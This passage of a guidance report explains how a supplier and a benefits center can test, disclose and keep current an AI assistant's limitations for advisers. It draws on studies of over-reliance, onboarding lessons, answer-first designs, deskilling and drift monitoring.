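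Advisers' opinions are a poor substitute for these measures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made errors with no visible sign. They were often highly confident while missing those errors, partly because they ran only generic checks. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, describing the AI's weaknesses changed how people used it but did not significantly affect how much they trusted it or how helpful they found it.

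Before the test, the supplier and the center should agree on what counts as success. They might require that advisers' acceptance of wrong answers fall by at least 20 percentage points and their acceptance of right answers by no more than 5. About 30 judgments per group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60%, but detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would take about 2,200 per group. Both numbers would be higher if each adviser judged several cases.

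The supplier could then add the results to the document. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes reporting how reliable a particular combination of people and AI is, how much supervision it needs and what it costs to run, alongside the usual model card. For the center, a statement that advisers who saw the notice still accepted 60% of wrong answers may be more useful than the assistant's accuracy, because it shows what share of the assistant's errors staff would miss.

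### Training that goes with the disclosure

Advisers may learn more from practice cases than from a notice, as long as they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who got this feedback followed an always-correct assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the correct assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Trust started high and fell only when people saw mistakes, so a practice session should include some of the assistant's real errors.

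Even then, a few examples may not be enough. In one of the experiments, students saw the assistant give four wrong answers in a row and were told each time that it was wrong. On a final question they felt unsure about, 61% still took its advice.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested lessons that teach people where an AI fails. People had to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs with an AI's help. Everyone first read a card listing the AI's accuracy for different kinds of image, such as 90% for those with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. Some people then took lessons. In each one, they judged an image, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read a description of similar images with advice on whether to rely on the AI for them. At the end, they repeated the lessons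 they had got wrong.

People who took the lessons and had the card were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had only read the card. The difference suggests what training can add to a written disclosure. But in a second experiment, with multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5, the lessons made no difference (74.4% with them and 75.0% without). The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already showed when it was unsure, and that participants had less to gain from knowing when to ignore it because it was much better at the task than they were.

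Cabrera and colleagues tested a disclosure closer to the center's notice. They told people that an AI was 90% accurate, and some people also saw a description of its much lower accuracy on certain kinds of item whenever one came up. People who saw these descriptions did better than people without AI at spotting fake reviews and identifying birds, but not at classifying satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate on their own. Their overall performance was not significantly different from that of people who had the AI alone, though the descriptions did help people tell two similar kinds of woodpecker apart.

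The fake review results show why a notice should include an instruction. For one kind of review, the AI was right only 20% of the time. There were two possible answers, so people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of the AI's suggestion. The description gave them the 20% figure, but they did no better on these reviews than people who hadn't seen the description.

The center could also make advisers commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people do this with questions about planning meals for diabetes. People who started with the right answer abandoned it 46% of the time when the AI was wrong, and people who started with a wrong answer corrected it 42% of the time when the AI was right. Deciding first didn't make them good at choosing when to change their minds. It may still have helped a little,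 but we can't tell, because nobody in the study saw the AI's answer straight away. Asking advisers to answer first would at least give the center a record of every disagreement, which a specialist could review.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that made people set goals and divide up a writing task before the AI produced a draft. In an experiment with 297 workers, the prompts improved the writing, and the benefit lasted into a second task without them. But people who had the prompts rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding, so a center that relied on a staff survey might drop a prompt that was working. The experiment measured writing quality, so it doesn't show whether such prompts help people catch errors.

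For appeals, the assistant could show the relevant guidance and leave the conclusion to the adviser. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this with people checking factual claims that the AI was less sure about. When the AI's own verdict was right, people who saw only its evidence and search results were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without them. When the AI's verdict was wrong, the two groups did about equally well (64.0% and 61.5%). These results are promising enough for the supplier to add a fourth group to its reader test.

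Advisers also need to stay able to do the work themselves, or they can't check the assistant. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practiced fractions. Some had an AI assistant that would give full answers on request, and some of these also got feedback on how much they were using it and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer. It also raised their odds of getting questions right by about half in a later test without AI. Awarding more points for using less help had no detectable effect.

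### Keeping the document true

The supplier should retest the assistant when it changes the underlying model, the model's instructions, the guidance the assistant uses or the software that hands over questions. It should also retest when the benefit rules change, even if the software stays the same. If only the center's mix of questions changes, the center can recalculate the assistant's expected accuracy from the existing results.

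The company that makes the underlying model might change it without telling the supplier. To detect this, the supplier can run the same 40 questions every week and look for changes in the answers. It should keep these questions secret and replace any that become outdated when the rules change.

The center needs its own check, such as having a specialist mark 50 randomly chosen calculations each month. If the assistant still gets 94% right, about three of the 50 should be wrong, and there is less than a 1% chance of finding eight or more. Finding that many would be a good reason to ask for a retest. Client complaints are a less reliable guide, because a client who gets too little money may never find out.

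Other warning signs are more questions that fit none of the four kinds, more disagreements between advisers and the assistant, and fewer questions handed over. A drop in use is harder to interpret. It might mean that the assistant has become less accurate, or only that advisers have gone back to old habits. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week trial of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, in which use tended to decline and staff needed continuing support from their organization.

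The supplier's head of testing should sign for the results and have the authority to withdraw them without the sales department's approval. The center's manager should sign for the instructions, because she knows who is available to check an answer and how much harm a mistake would do. After an update, the advisers need to hear what has improved and what has become worse. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend telling users about changes to a model so that they can adjust their expectations.

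A new instruction or a redesigned notice requires another reader test, but a new accuracy figure doesn't. If nobody has signed a new version by April 1, 2027, the assistant should mark every kind of question "untested" until someone signs one.
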